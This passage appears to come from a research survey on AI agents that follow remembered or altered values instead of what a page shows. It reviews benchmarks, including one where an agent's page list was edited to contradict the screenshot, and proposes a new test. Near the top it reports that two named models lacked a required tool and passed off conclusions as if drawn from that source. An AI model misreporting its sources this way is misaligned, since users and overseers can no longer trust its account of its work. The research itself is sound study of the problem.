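Only the first step contains a mistake about the page. The later arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer who checks it will find nothing wrong. The final report makes this worse by attributing a remembered number to a source. Agents sometimes misreport where their conclusions came from. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), researchers removed the tool for reading a student's application on a financial-aid portal. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools and presented their conclusions as if they came from the required source. In another case with a missing tool, Claude Opus 4.7 told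 the user about the problem and offered three options.

As a safeguard, an agent can store each number along with where and when it read it, and reread the page just before any step that is hard to undo. In the example, rereading the price before step 4 would probably have stopped the order, unless the model recalled €180 again.

#### What tests of agents have covered

No published study appears to have followed an agent through a task after editing a screenshot, dashboard or web page to contradict what the model remembers. CVLAT's results come from single questions about single charts, so they are not failure rates for agents. ContraTable's larger gaps on longer questions suggest that errors could build up over a task, but the models it tested only answered questions about text.

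The closest test compares the screen with the page's underlying text. Many agents receive a screenshot together with a written list of the page's elements, and the two can disagree. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the screenshots of real web pages and changed one value in the list. The models chose between fixed options, and the value on the screen counted as correct. From the screenshot alone, seven models read the value correctly 85% to 93% of the time. When they also received the altered list, they chose its value in 30% to 75% of the cases they had read correctly. People chose the altered value 3% of the time on a sample of the questions.

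The same thing happened on live pages that nobody had edited. When a clock or price ticker changed after the list was captured but before the screenshot was taken, four open models reported the outdated value 38% to 88% of the time. There were only 42 such cases, from 11 sites. An agent watching a dashboard could easily run into this problem, and the error would look like a stale memory even though the old value was in the agent's input.

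Zhang and colleagues also tested three open models on short web tasks in which only the first step had a conflict. When a task needed at least two steps and the model followed the altered text at the first, it failed 97% to 100% of the time. The rate could be quite different for recalled numbers, because an agent that notes down a wrong number may still be able to reach the right page, whereas a wrong click takes it to a different one.

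Telling a model which source to trust worked when it had to give an answer, but not when it had to act. A reminder that the screenshot was authoritative cut GPT-5.4's rate of following the altered text from 51% to 5%. A similar reminder barely helped four open models that had to click on something, because they chose what to click from the altered list. A check that compared the chosen element with its picture, and searched for another if they didn't match, reduced errors from nearly 100% to between 56% and 75%.

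Two other tests could supply parts of the missing experiment. *DashboardQA* (Kartha, Masry and colleagues, 2025) contains 405 questions about 112 real interactive dashboards. The best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 38.69% correctly, and agents had trouble both finding the right controls and reading the charts. The dashboards contain unedited public data, so some correct answers could come from memory. *AgentHeal* (2026) uses an artificial web of 161 sites in which misleading look-alike pages carry different values from the real page. Its documents are invented, so a model can't recall the answers, but the distinct values show which page an answer came from.

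Researchers could combine the two by editing well-known figures on a working dashboard and giving the agent a task that depends on them. The shown value, the remembered value and any outdated value in the page's text should each lead to a different final action. In the monitor example, the agent would decline the order if it used the page's €210 and place it if it used the remembered €180. The test would also need a control version with unfamiliar products.
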